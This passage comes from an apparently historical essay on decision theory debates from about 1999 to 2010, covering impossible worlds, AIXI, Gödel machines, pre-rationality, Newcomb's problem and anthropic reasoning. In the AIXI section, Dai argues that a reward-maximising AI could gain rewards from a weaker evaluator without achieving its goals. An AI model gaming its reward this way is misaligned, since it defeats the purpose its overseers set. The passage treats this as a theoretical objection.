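While the thread was running, the *Review of Economic Studies* published Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), which tried to rebuild decision theory for agents like Dai's guesser. Lipman traced the difficulty to the definition of a state of the world as a complete and consistent description of how things might be. If every state is consistent, anyone who is certain of the axioms of set theory must also be certain of all its theorems. To describe someone who is certain of the axioms but not of every theorem, the theory must also include inconsistent states. Lipman had already used such states in 1991, and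 Hintikka called them impossible possible worlds.

Dai's guesser considers ten worlds, one for each digit, and nine of them are impossible. The guesser can apply Bayes's rule to these worlds exactly as to ten ordinary possibilities. Computing the digit would rule out the nine impossible ones.

*Impossible states at work* (Cozic, 2005) gives a small example of learning a logical fact in this way. Someone considers whether it is sunny and whether it is windy. They assign a probability of 1/8 to each of the four possible combinations, and the remaining 1/2 to an impossible world in which "it is sunny" is true but "it is sunny or windy" is false.

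| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| It is sunny | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| It is sunny or windy | 3/8 | 3/4 |

At first the person finds the second statement less likely than the first, although the first implies it. When they notice the implication, they rule out the impossible world and divide the remaining probabilities by 1/2, which makes the second statement at least as likely as the first.

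Lipman had three objections to giving Savage's agent these extra worlds and leaving the rest of the theory alone. The agent would have to rank a vastly larger set of acts, which is an odd way to model limited reasoning. The theory would need worlds as strange as one where 200 times 1 isn't 200, with no account of why to include them. It would also require the agent to have sensible preferences after learning something absurd, for example that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

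Lipman therefore inferred the impossible worlds from a person's choices. In a variant of his earlier example of a choice between two prizes, a person can take $100 or a box that holds $200 unless the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1. If the digit isn't 1, a person who takes the $100 must still think a world where it is 1 is possible.

Lipman's formal theory starts with the preferences a person has after receiving a consistent set of statements I and thinking about it for as long as they choose. Two sets of statements are logically equivalent if they are true in the same possible worlds. Ordinary expected utility theory requires the same preferences after either set, but Lipman's agent may miss the equivalence and choose differently. If the agent's preferences are the same after either set, Lipman counts the agent as recognising the equivalence. He writes I ≥* J, meaning that I is at least as informative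 to the agent as J, if the agent recognises I as equivalent to J or to I and J combined.

Lipman has two main axioms.

- Representability: after any set of statements, the agent's preferences among acts can be described by a utility function, so they are complete and transitive.
- Consistency: if I ≥* J and J ≥* K, then I ≥* K. Also, I ≥* J exactly when I is at least as informative as each single statement in J.

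These axioms, together with a technical condition such as that the language contains at least one contradiction, guarantee an expected utility representation. The representation has a set of worlds, including all the possible ones and perhaps some impossible ones, and a probability for each world. After learning I, the agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility across the worlds in which I is true.

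Both parts of the consistency axiom exclude some familiar kinds of limited reasoning. Suppose a student can derive J from I in an hour, and K from J in another hour, but has only one hour. For this student I ≥* J and J ≥* K, but not I ≥* K. Lipman acknowledged that his theory leaves out such agents, the ones the value of computation was meant to describe. The theory also excludes someone who learns more from two statements together than from each separately.

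The theorem is weak as a standard of rational choice because it fits so many agents. The set of worlds isn't unique, and nothing restricts what the agent expects an act to yield in an impossible world. The axioms include no version of the sure-thing principle. Lipman showed that even a perfect logician who violates that principle, as people do in the Allais choices, can be represented as maximising expected utility over an enlarged set of worlds. His theory therefore allows Dai's guesser to give each digit a probability of 1/10, but also allows almost any other distribution.

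### AIXI and the location of goals

In April 2002 Dai posted the abstract of Lipman's paper to everything-list and asked who else was interested in how decision theory applies if all universes exist. H. J. Ruhl was interested but couldn't make sense of decisions at all, since each state of a universe follows from the last by computation or by chance. A week after Dai's post, Marcus Hutter, a researcher at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, offered the list a decision maker that he said was optimal in any environment. He assumed only that the environment is sampled from a computable but unknown probability distribution.

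Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, had described this agent two years earlier. It is now known as AIXI. In each round the agent sends an action to the environment and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The environment is a program q that the agent doesn't know, so AIXI considers every program that fits its experience so far. A program ℓ(q) bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), which favours simple explanations. In round k, AIXI chooses

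aₖ = argmax over aₖ Σ over xₖ … max over aₘ Σ over xₘ of [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Here xₖ is what the agent receives in round k, including the reward rₖ, and m is the last round. The final sum covers all programs that would produce this whole sequence of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. The alternating sums and maxima mean that AIXI averages over what it might observe and assumes it will choose well in later rounds too.

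Suppose it is the last round and only two programs fit the agent's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Pulling a lever gives a reward of 5 if the shorter program is the real one and 0 if the longer one is, while leaving it alone gives 3 in either case. Pulling the lever has an expected reward of 0.8 × 5 = 4, so AIXI pulls it. If there were more rounds, AIXI could also use the reward to eliminate one of the programs.

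AIXI is an expected utility maximiser with a particular prior, so it offers one answer to where a rational agent's probabilities should come from. But no computer can run it, because it needs the output of every program, including programs that may never stop. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls it more a formal definition than an algorithm. AIXI also avoids Dai's original problem, because some of the programs it considers compute the digit of pi. Once it had worked out how the environment rewarded guesses about pi, it would already have the digit. Hutter told the list that logic matters for agents with limited resources but "plays no role in the unrestricted model".

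Dai objected that AIXI's real goals are in the environment's program, because that program determines when the agent is rewarded. People want particular things to happen and have no interest in maximising an abstract number. If the part of the environment that evaluates the agent's actions is less intelligent than the agent, the agent can find ways to get rewards without achieving anything. Dai compared this to drug abuse. Assuming an evaluator as clever as the agent only moves the problem elsewhere.

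Dai suggested making the evaluation part of the agent. Its goals would then have to concern the state of the world, as people's goals do when they care about what happens after they die. Russell and Subramanian had also defined utility over everything that happens in an environment, but their program didn't need to contain the utility function. Dai's agent would contain it, and would have to recognise what its goals referred to inside whatever program its environment turned out to be. He expected this to be very difficult, because there was little theory about the internal states of programs in general. His objection is a reason to doubt that maximising reward captures instrumental rationality, though it doesn't contradict Hutter's claims about maximising reward.

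In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) also challenged the assumption that the environment is computable. Dai imagined aliens offering to sell us sealed boxes that they say can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved no computer can do in general. A free sample passes every test. An AI whose prior covers only computable worlds, as AIXI's does, gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero and forbids the sale. Even if the box has been right about all programs up to some length, the AI gives it only about a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being right about programs 100 bits longer.

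Dai thought that people would eventually believe the aliens, and that a rational agent should be able to as well. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that a finite mind can't distinguish something uncomputable from something too hard for it to compute. Hal Finney, another list member, was willing to accept the AI's conclusion that the aliens were cheating. A broader prior that allowed for such boxes would only postpone the difficulty, since it would give zero probability to some still more powerful device.

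### Agents that act on proofs

By 2005 Dai was pressing the original question on SL4. Yudkowsky conceded that Dai was correct and that mathematical reasoning is "not usually regarded as the domain of probability theory". He pointed to work on impossible possible worlds and said he was trying to figure out how to integrate it with decision theory.

Dai (2005), in *mathematical reasoning*, replied that this work had produced little beyond a formalism and didn't explain how people come to believe some unproved conjectures and not others. He also argued that AIXI-tl and the Gödel machine, two designs for agents with limited computing power, treat unproved mathematical conjectures as unchangeable assumptions. By his account, each starts with a policy that takes some conjectures for granted, if only implicitly, and looks for provable improvements to it. The agent can't drop one of these conjectures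 unless it can prove that doing so won't lower expected utility.

AIXI-tl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per round. Before acting, it searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs it can prove never overestimate the reward they will earn. In each round, every remaining program outputs an action and a reward estimate, and AIXI-tl takes the action with the highest estimate. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computation takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. With l = 100, there are more than 10³⁰ programs to run.

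Jürgen Schmidhuber, also at IDSIA, proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It starts with a program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the utility function and all the initial code. According to *Gödel Machines*, the machine rewrites any part of itself as soon as it finds a proof that making the change now is better than continuing to search for a different one.

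Suppose a Gödel machine protects its messages with a slow cipher, and a faster one is secure only if a certain conjecture is true. The machine would gain 10 by rewriting itself to use the faster cipher if the conjecture is true, and lose 10 if it is false. A person who had seen many attempts to refute the conjecture fail might be 95% sure of it, and would switch for an expected gain of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. If the machine's axioms treat mathematics as settled, the expected gain is either 10 or −10, and the machine can't prove which without settling the conjecture. It will therefore keep the slow cipher however much other evidence accumulates, so Dai's argument is correct in this case.

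But the assumption doesn't have to be permanent. Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* points out that the machine can start with any problem solver. That could include one that revises its opinion of conjectures as evidence comes in. Such a machine could change ciphers without rewriting itself, though it would still need a proof to change how it weighs evidence. Its designer could also choose axioms that assign probabilities to unproved statements. This would require a theory of what those probabilities should be, which Dai had been asking for since 1999.

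Dai had discussed the machine's standard of proof with Yudkowsky in October 2004, in an exchange that appeared on both the AGI and SL4 lists. Yudkowsky had suggested separating rewrites of the proof checker from all other rewrites. Dai thought suitable axioms would be enough, if they allowed the machine to replace its checker only after proving that the new one would accept exactly the same proofs as the old one. Such a machine could become faster at checking proofs, but it could never come to accept weaker evidence.

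AIXI-tl fits Dai's description less well, because it considers all short programs from the start and has no initial policy to improve. But its dependence on proof has a similar effect. Suppose program A will earn 10 if a conjecture is true and 4 if it is false, while program B will certainly earn 5. If the conjecture is true but has no proof of the permitted length, AIXI-tl can't accept an estimate above 4 from program A, so it follows program B and earns 5 instead of 10.

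Schmidhuber (2005) was not troubled by the limits of proof, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". Cryptography, Dai's own field, suggests that humans can do more than this. Cryptographers may judge wrongly, but they constantly have to choose between ciphers without a proof that any of them is secure. Such a proof would first have to show that P ≠ NP, which is, roughly, the open conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. People who try to break ciphers also use algorithms that they can't prove will work.

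Dai considered the reply that a sufficiently powerful AI could prove or disprove every conjecture that mattered in practice. He wasn't convinced, because the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had argued that many natural questions may be independent of the usual axioms, so that no amount of computing would settle them. Chaitin wanted mathematicians to work more like physicists and accept new principles based on their results. Dai thought that applied mathematicians already largely did this, but that nobody knew how to formalise the process so that an AI could do it. Logical induction, published in 2016, was an attempt to formalise part of this process.

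## Whether rationality can judge itself: Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2001 to 2006

A Gödel machine can replace its own methods of reasoning, but only after using those methods to prove that the change is worthwhile. People who suspect that their reasoning is faulty likewise have to use that reasoning to check it. In July 2001, in a discussion on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that rationality is "incomplete" and that something outside it could dictate whether he should be rational. He thought that rationality judges the other parts of the mind, including which of them matter and which are too dangerous to use, and he had never found anything that judged rationality in the same way.

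In *Meta-Rationality*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) replied on 15 July that Yudkowsky's claim was the essential idea of what he called meta-rationality, which means being aware of one's own irrationality and having some way to counter it. But the claim was about the standard of rational thought, while Hanson was interested in what people can do. Someone can agree that only reasoning can correct reasoning and still doubt that most people reason well enough to correct themselves.

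### Savings plans and paternalism

Economists had long argued about whether markets or governments do worse at coordinating people who know what they want. Research on addiction and biased beliefs had drawn attention to what Hanson called "human failure", the tendency to choose badly even when nobody else's choices matter. Writers on human failure often recommended the policies that a wise and benevolent authority would adopt, and Hanson thought they seldom took meta-rationality seriously.

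One of his examples is a saver who expects to "live for the moment" later and spend everything. She can choose a savings plan that doesn't let her withdraw all the money at once. Similarly, someone who might foolishly sign certain contracts can choose a legal system in which arbitrators may void them. Neither has to cure the weakness if they foresee it in time. An expected utility maximiser whose preferences never change would not need such a savings plan, because she would never withdraw the money unwisely.

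If most people are meta-rational, it may be enough to tell them about their biases or give them more ways to control themselves, but paternalistic regulation might benefit them if most are not. Hanson added that regulators may be just as irrational as everyone else, or that the harm from their own interests may outweigh the benefit of their better judgement. He didn't think anyone could settle the question yet.

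Someone might favour regulation for other people but want an exemption for herself because she believes she is meta-rational. Hanson warned that she may be deceiving herself. If 80% of people believe they can manage their biases but only 30% can, at least five in eight of those who believe it are wrong. Her confidence is therefore poor evidence that she can manage hers, and she would do better to check whether she has kept to her past plans. The same warning applies to Yudkowsky's remark that he had never found anything outside rationality with the power to judge it, since he was relying on his own rationality when he made it.

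### Evolution as a rational process

Yudkowsky (2002) tied rationality to Bayes's rule in *Rationality, intelligence, evolution*, a post to the SL4 list on 18 September 2002. He called a physical process rational if one can view it as an imperfect approximation of Bayesian updating. Such a process encounters something that varies and undergoes a lasting change that depends on what it encountered. Because the world has regularities, the change sometimes makes later successes possible. He defined an intelligence more narrowly, as a physical system that achieves things by using an internal model of the world. He defined human rationality as the degree to which reasoning follows Bayes's rule consistently and correctly, rather than only occasionally.

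Evolution therefore counts as a rational process, although nobody is doing any thinking. Suppose a fifth of the rabbits in a population carry a gene for speed and leave three times as many offspring as the others. If the offspring always inherit their parents' type, the gene's share of the next generation is

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

Bayes's rule gives the same figure for a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.2, after evidence three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The comparison helps explain how a blind process can produce well-adapted animals, because past success carries information about future success and gene frequencies come to reflect it. Yudkowsky also concluded that reason can use any method evolution uses, because a Bayesian reasoner with enough computing power could understand the method and choose to use it.

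The definition explains much less about choice. Bayes's rule covers how to revise probabilities, but not how to act on them. Two walkers may agree on a 60% chance of rain and still disagree about taking an umbrella. Even if they also agree on the utilities, the definition doesn't settle whether they should maximise expected utility or follow Buchak's rule.

The claim is also hard to test. Yudkowsky wrote that evolution and people, insofar as they work, work because they imperfectly mirror Bayes's rule. If every success counts as mirroring the rule and every failure as departing from it, no observation could count against the claim. *Against strong bayesianism* quotes a later version of the claim, that Bayesian probability theory can explain both the successes and the failures of any approximation. The essay considers Blockhead, an AI imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that consists only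 of a lookup table. If the table already contains the best action for every situation, the machine performs perfectly without updating any beliefs. One could reply that whoever filled in the table must have learned which actions were best, but then the claim is about the table's history rather than how the machine works.

To test the claim, researchers would have to measure how closely people follow Bayes's rule separately from how well they succeed. They could give people problems with known probabilities, score how accurately each person revises their estimates, and see whether the most accurate people also do best at other tasks. The results for take-the-best suggest the relationship would not be simple, since ignoring most of the evidence sometimes improved predictions.

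### Who should fear exploitation

Hanson (2001) had already questioned the usual reasons for wanting to be consistent. In *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, from February 2001, he pointed out that they all seem to come down to a fear of exploitation by outsiders. People with intransitive preferences risk becoming money pumps, and those with incoherent probabilities risk a Dutch book. A clever speaker can persuade someone with contradictory beliefs of anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. If irrationality led only to occasional chance losses, avoiding it might not be worth much effort. The arguments are therefore strongest for people who expect to deal with malicious traders, and Hanson compared the fear of exploitation to xenophobia.

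The same arguments apply to groups. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 70% and Ben thinks it is 30%. A bookmaker charges each of them $65 for a ticket. Ann's ticket pays $100 if it rains, and Ben's pays $100 if it doesn't. The bookmaker collects $130 and pays out $100, so together they lose $30 whatever the weather, even though each expects to gain $5. They could have kept the $30 by betting with each other, if they had known each other and trusted each other to pay.

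Once the members of a group have made all the trades and bets they want with one another, no one outside can profit in this way, and the group acts towards outsiders like a single rational agent. But economists don't usually advise groups to keep middlemen out until the members have finished trading. A middleman with lower costs typically makes the members better off, and trading with one also makes the group act more like a single agent. Many towns work hard to attract businesses that will "exploit" them in this sense. Hanson concluded that avoiding exploitation can't be the main reason to be rational, because exploitation helps to produce rationality.

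This argument is more convincing for groups than for individuals. A middleman who connects a buyer and a seller leaves both with something they prefer. The collector who pays $30 to get her own painting back gains nothing, unless parts of her mind have separate interests that the trades served. Hanson thought of minds in roughly this way. In 2008, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Which Parts Are "Me"?*, he said that each person contains whole societies, whose coalitions sometimes declare themselves to be the real self. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly stable coalition seemed to have gained control of his fingers, and Hanson suspected that it was less stable than it appeared.

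Hanson also offered a conjecture about why people care more about consistency in individuals than in groups. Less able minds may find it harder to stay consistent, and inconsistencies are fairly easy to notice, so people may have evolved to display consistency as a sign of good genes. Even if the conjecture is correct, consistency may still be useful for other reasons.

### Beliefs about the origin of a prior

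In the same essay Hanson asked why theorists expect a person to keep the same prior throughout life but allow two people to have different ones. An unbroken chain of causes connects an adult to her younger self, and a similar chain connects her to her parents. If the first chain is a reason to share a prior, the second seems to be one too, in which case siblings should also share one. This matters because people often explain their disagreements by saying they have different priors. According to *Are Disagreements Honest?*, which Hanson wrote with a colleague, honest truth-seekers with a common prior should not knowingly disagree.

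Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, developed this into a formal argument about what people can consistently believe about the origin of their priors. In standard models every agent knows everyone's prior, so nobody can be uncertain about how the priors came about. Hanson therefore imagined a "pre-agent" for each agent i, who doesn't yet know which priors nature will assign. The pre-agent's probabilities, qᵢ, are called a pre-prior. If nature assigns the priors p₁, …, pₙ to the n agents, the pre-rationality condition is

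qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E) for every event E.

If a pre-agent learned which priors everyone would get and updated on this, it would arrive at agent i's own prior. The condition applies to every possible assignment of priors, including the actual one.

Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open, and so infinite. Suppose the first gives an open universe a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.3. If nature had swapped their priors, the first would have assigned it 0.3. To be pre-rational, she must therefore believe that an open universe has a probability of 0.8 given the actual assignment of priors, but only 0.3 given the swap. The second must believe the reverse. Each must think that their own prior is correlated with the truth and that the other's adds no information. If either thinks a swap was equally likely whether or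 not the universe is open, the two probabilities must be equal.

Such a belief is hard to justify by genetics. Siblings inherit their parents' genes at random, so whether someone gets a gene for optimism doesn't depend on whether optimism is warranted. Hanson concluded that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. He assumed only that each person's prior and pre-prior are consistent with each other, not that everyone has the same pre-prior.

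One may doubt whether people should treat how their priors were assigned as evidence at all. The related reflection principle requires an agent's present probabilities to be a weighted average of her future ones. *Superconditioning* (2024) reports wide agreement that this requirement does not hold in general, because beliefs can change for reasons other than new evidence.

### A prior chosen by a coin toss

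Wei Dai (2009), in *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's "Pre-Rationality"*, tested the condition on a simpler case. A programmer builds an AI with a prior about a single future coin toss. The programmer tosses another coin to decide whether the AI will give heads a probability of 0.6 or 0.4. Pre-rationality requires

q(heads | the AI's prior is 0.6) = 0.6 and q(heads | the AI's prior is 0.4) = 0.4.

But the two tosses are independent, so the choice of prior carries no information about the second toss. The two left-hand sides must be equal, and no pre-prior can satisfy both equations.

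Hanson suggested that an agent in this position should change its prior to whatever the condition prescribes. Dai replied that this wouldn't help. An AI that assigns heads a probability of 0.6 will also use 0.6 in its account of how the programmer made it, so the calculation returns 0.6 again. The condition fails only for the AI it would have been if the programmer's coin had landed the other way. Six days later, in *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Dai proposed that each version of the AI could infer from the symmetry between them that if it moved to 0.5, the other would too. This solution depends on the two versions being nearly symmetric, and people with different genes are not.

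A commenter described a case in which the pre-rationality condition seems wrong. Riana wins a kit for building an AI in a lottery, and her AI correctly believes that any ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If the superstitious Sally had won the kit, the AI would have given her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI can sensibly regard that other version of itself as mistaken, but doing so violates pre-rationality. Hanson agreed, but said he was mainly concerned with people who all accept that none of them is crazy, and wanted to rule out different priors as an excuse for their disagreements. This restriction matters because people in a serious dispute often think the other side is being unreasonable.

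Dai also asked why the condition should apply only to beliefs. If people should treat their priors as information about how they came to exist, perhaps they should treat their utility functions the same way, and then everyone would end up with the same values. Dai took this as a reason to doubt pre-rationality. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world and values are about the person, so values can reasonably change when only the person does. In his later post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he added that calling an event unlikely is different from calling its outcomes unimportant.

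In the same exchange Hanson held that a person whose preferences change over time is no more irrational than two people whose preferences differ. This complicates his 2001 savings plan, because the later self who wants to spend everything may not be irrational, and the plan may only impose the earlier self's preferences on the later one.

In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (2018), Abram Demski agreed with Hanson that something is wrong with the AI in Dai's example, even though it breaks no law of probability. But he doubted that a rule about pre-priors could persuade an agent that has no pre-prior. Hanson answered that he was trying to add another constraint to those already known, and that nobody should expect a complete method for becoming rational.

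### Futures that nobody can specify

In October 2008 a commenter on *Which Parts Are "Me"?* challenged expected utility more directly. The commenter was almost certainly Jef Allbright, a technical manager from Santa Barbara, since the comment continues his side of an argument with Yudkowsky and mentions riding up to San Jose. The commenter argued that goals and expected utility are coherent only to the extent that one can specify the future they refer to. Pointing to a future or naming it isn't enough; one needs a model of it that one could question and interact with. Over longer periods the possibilities multiply and there is less to base a prior on, so rational choice becomes mainly a matter of carrying one's present values forward, as they evolve, by learning to interact more effectively with one's surroundings.

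For example, someone deciding whether to have a child can't list the outcomes as the walker listed wet and dry, and becoming a parent may change what they value. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, had pointed out that one can restate goals in terms of utility, but if Allbright was right, the same problem remains. Yudkowsky had already told Allbright that his abstract concepts were "fake", and Allbright acknowledged that examples and references would have helped his case.

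On SL4 in 2004, Michael Wilson rejected Allbright's earlier claim that the future is inherently unknowable. Wilson thought nobody yet knew how far one could predict it, and that this would depend on simplifying assumptions. He also held that rational agents will always achieve their goals more efficiently in the long run than agents with improvised rules, but this doesn't address the case of someone who can't yet say what their goals will be.

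Expected utility doesn't require accurate prediction. An agent can assign probabilities to outcomes as vague as "the child is happy", provided it can compare them with the alternatives. But Savage had admitted that he had no general rule for isolating a problem small enough to treat this way, and Allbright's objection applies where people can't isolate one. Allbright's alternative has a similar gap, because it includes no way to decide which of two courses of action is the more effective interaction.

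## From single acts to decision procedures, 2001 to 2010 and after

Russell and Subramanian judged programs instead of acts because thinking takes time. Another reason applies even to agents that think instantly. If other people can predict how someone will choose, or if copies of her face the same choice elsewhere, her decision procedure can matter in ways that her single act does not. Dai and Yudkowsky developed accounts of rational choice for such cases, first on mailing lists and then, from 2009, on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality.

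### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

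| | Predicted: opaque box only | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act. Taking one box has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so under this theory you should take one. The answer would be the same if the predictor were right only 51% of the time.

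In causal decision theory, an act's value depends only on what it would cause, and your choice can't change what is already in the box. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the theory implies that you should take both.

Both theories maximise expected utility but use different probabilities. Savage avoided the question by giving each state the same probability whatever the agent does. Philosophers still disagree about the answer. In a 2020 survey, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% taking one.

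The usual case against the evidential theory involves a gene that makes people enjoy chewing gum and also gives them a throat disease. Gum itself is harmless. Chewing it would be evidence that you have the gene, but refusing it would not change your genes. The evidential theory seems to advise refusing, which most decision theorists consider a mistake.

### Reasoning alike and keeping agreements

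Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a prisoner's dilemma that he ran by letter with 20 friends. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to a separate game with each of the other 19. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected.

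Hofstadter hoped his friends would notice that they all faced the same problem. If reasoning leads to one correct answer, they should all reach it, just as two children who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Either everyone cooperates and gets $57, or everyone defects and gets $19, so they should cooperate. He called people superrational if they reason this way and expect one another to do the same. The argument doesn't require one person's choice to cause another's, so it applies even if the others have already sealed their answers in envelopes.

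Fourteen friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Some of the cooperators had other reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected.

The experiment shows how much the argument depends on people thinking alike, though it can't determine what the friends should have done. In a two-player game with these payoffs, let c be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as you. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3c and defecting has c + 5(1 − c), so cooperating is better only if c is above 5/7, or about 71%. Among Hofstadter's friends, two people picked at random made the same choice 56% of the time.

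Hofstadter also considered a contest in which twenty people may each send a telegram, and a sender wins a billion dollars only if nobody else sends one. If they all reason alike, their best plan is for each to roll a 20-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up. This gives about a 38% chance that someone wins. A player whose number doesn't come up may be tempted to send one anyway, since otherwise he has no chance. Hofstadter answered that someone who would ignore the die never really decided to abide by it.

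In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defended cooperation without assuming that people reason alike. His constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for him at the time. Gauthier thought people could judge one another's character with better than chance accuracy, though not perfectly.

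Suppose a population is half constrained and half straightforward maximisers, with Hofstadter's payoffs. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one, and cooperates, 10% of the time. The constrained maximiser then earns an average of 0.5 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 1) = 1.75, and the straightforward maximiser earns 0.5 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.20. If the error rate is 40% instead, the constrained maximiser earns 1.60 and the straightforward maximiser earns 1.80.

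Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Derek Parfit had rejected this inference in 1984. He imagined a robber who threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though he then behaves irrationally under its influence. The later proposals for judging whole policies face the same objection.

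### Choosing for every copy

Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, reached a similar idea through puzzles about observers that he had been discussing since 1999. Anthropic reasoning treats your existence as an observer as evidence. It requires a reference class, the set of observers from which you regard yourself as a random sample, and there was no agreed way to choose one.

Dai imagined an oracle, a machine without consciousness that answers questions to promote some goal. It simulates every possible world and finds all the copies of itself that are about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all the copies gave that answer, then gives the one that best promotes its goal. The oracle never has to estimate how likely it is to be any particular copy. Dai thought people could choose in the same way.

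Dai's method turns a disagreement about probability into one about what to value. In 1999 he had imagined a machine that creates one person if a digit of pi is odd and ten if it is even. Suppose that everyone it creates can pay $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is even. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, as the Self-Indication Axiom is now known, you should give "even" a probability of 10/11 and buy the ticket. Under Dai's method, you consider what happens if everyone buys. In the even world ten people gain $0.20 each, for a total of $2, and in the odd world one person loses $0.80. If the two worlds count equally, buying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $0.80 = $0.60 to someone who cares about the total gain. To someone who cares about the average gain per person, it is worth 0.5 × $0.20 − 0.5 × $0.80 = −$0.30.

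The physicist Jacques Mallah objected that you still need to know how common each type of conscious thought is across the universes, and he believed that any reasonable goal must concern conscious thoughts. Dai replied that someone can care about any feature of the whole structure of computation, as long as the goal isn't contradictory or self-defeating. He also argued that anthropic reasoning can't be separated from decision theory, because nothing constrains beliefs that never affect what you do. Dai's method gives no clear advice to someone who wants money only for herself and not for her other copies.

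### Copies as players in a game

Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, imagined copies that win prizes for the person they came from. That person may prefer a TV to a stereo but would rather have one of each than two TVs. Finney thought that the experiences of separate copies couldn't interact, so their values should add up. The argument for independence is similar, since someone who gets the pear or the apple never gets the plum as well. But in Dai's example one person receives all the prizes, so the value of one can depend on the others.

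Dai told Finney that decision theorists had historically found and removed unnecessary constraints, as when they replaced money with utility. But on 27 June he retracted his argument against the Self-Sampling Assumption because he had treated a problem with several choosers as if it had only one.

To explain the mistake, Dai described two copies of a person, A and B, who each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. The original person wins a good TV if A chooses 1 and a worse TV if A chooses 2. The original also wins a stereo if B chooses 1 and a good TV if B chooses 2. The original prefers even the worse TV to the stereo. The table gives some possible utilities for the combined prizes.

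| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | good TV and stereo: 10 | two good TVs: 8 |
| A chooses 2 | worse TV and stereo: 5 | worse TV and good TV: 7 |

A copy that thinks only about the prize it will win chooses option 2, because a worse TV or a good TV seems better than a good TV or a stereo. If both copies reason like this, the original gets 7 instead of 10.

If a copy expects the other to choose 1, choosing 1 as well gives 10 for certain. Choosing 2 gives 5 if it is A and 8 if it is B, or 6.5 on average. Neither copy gains by switching alone, so both choosing 1 is an equilibrium. With these utilities, both choosing 2 is also an equilibrium, because staying with 2 gives 7 and switching alone gives 6.5. Dai suggested that the copies could agree in advance, or tacitly, on the better equilibrium.

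Dai also used game theory to reject his earlier advice to think of yourself as all your copies at once. In his Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners don't remember which of them is A and which is B. They each get one year if both cooperate and five if both defect. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who imagines being both will cooperate. But if he cares only about his own sentence and expects the other to cooperate, he can reduce it from a year to three months by defecting, whichever prisoner he is. Dai found it intuitive that such a prisoner should defect, though Hofstadter would have advised cooperation.

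In August 2002 Dai turned this analysis into a general framework for choosing when many universes exist. To test a strategy a, the agent assumes that everyone it might be will use a, and considers what would happen if it alone switched to another strategy a′. The expected utility of a′ is

Σ P(description) × P(position) × P(effects) × U(result).

The sum covers every full description of the multiverse, every observer the agent might be within it, and every account of what its switch would cause. If no a′ scores higher than a, then a is an equilibrium. In the game with the TVs, both strategies are equilibria, so the framework doesn't determine which to choose.

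Some of the descriptions may be inconsistent, an idea Dai took from Lipman. If every logically consistent universe exists, a logically omniscient agent already knows the whole multiverse and has nothing left to decide. Dai couldn't say what probabilities to give unproved mathematical statements. He also pointed out that doubling the probability of a position and halving its utility leaves the sum unchanged. One can likewise describe the disagreement between the buyers of the $0.80 ticket as a difference in probabilities or in values.

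### The Golden Law

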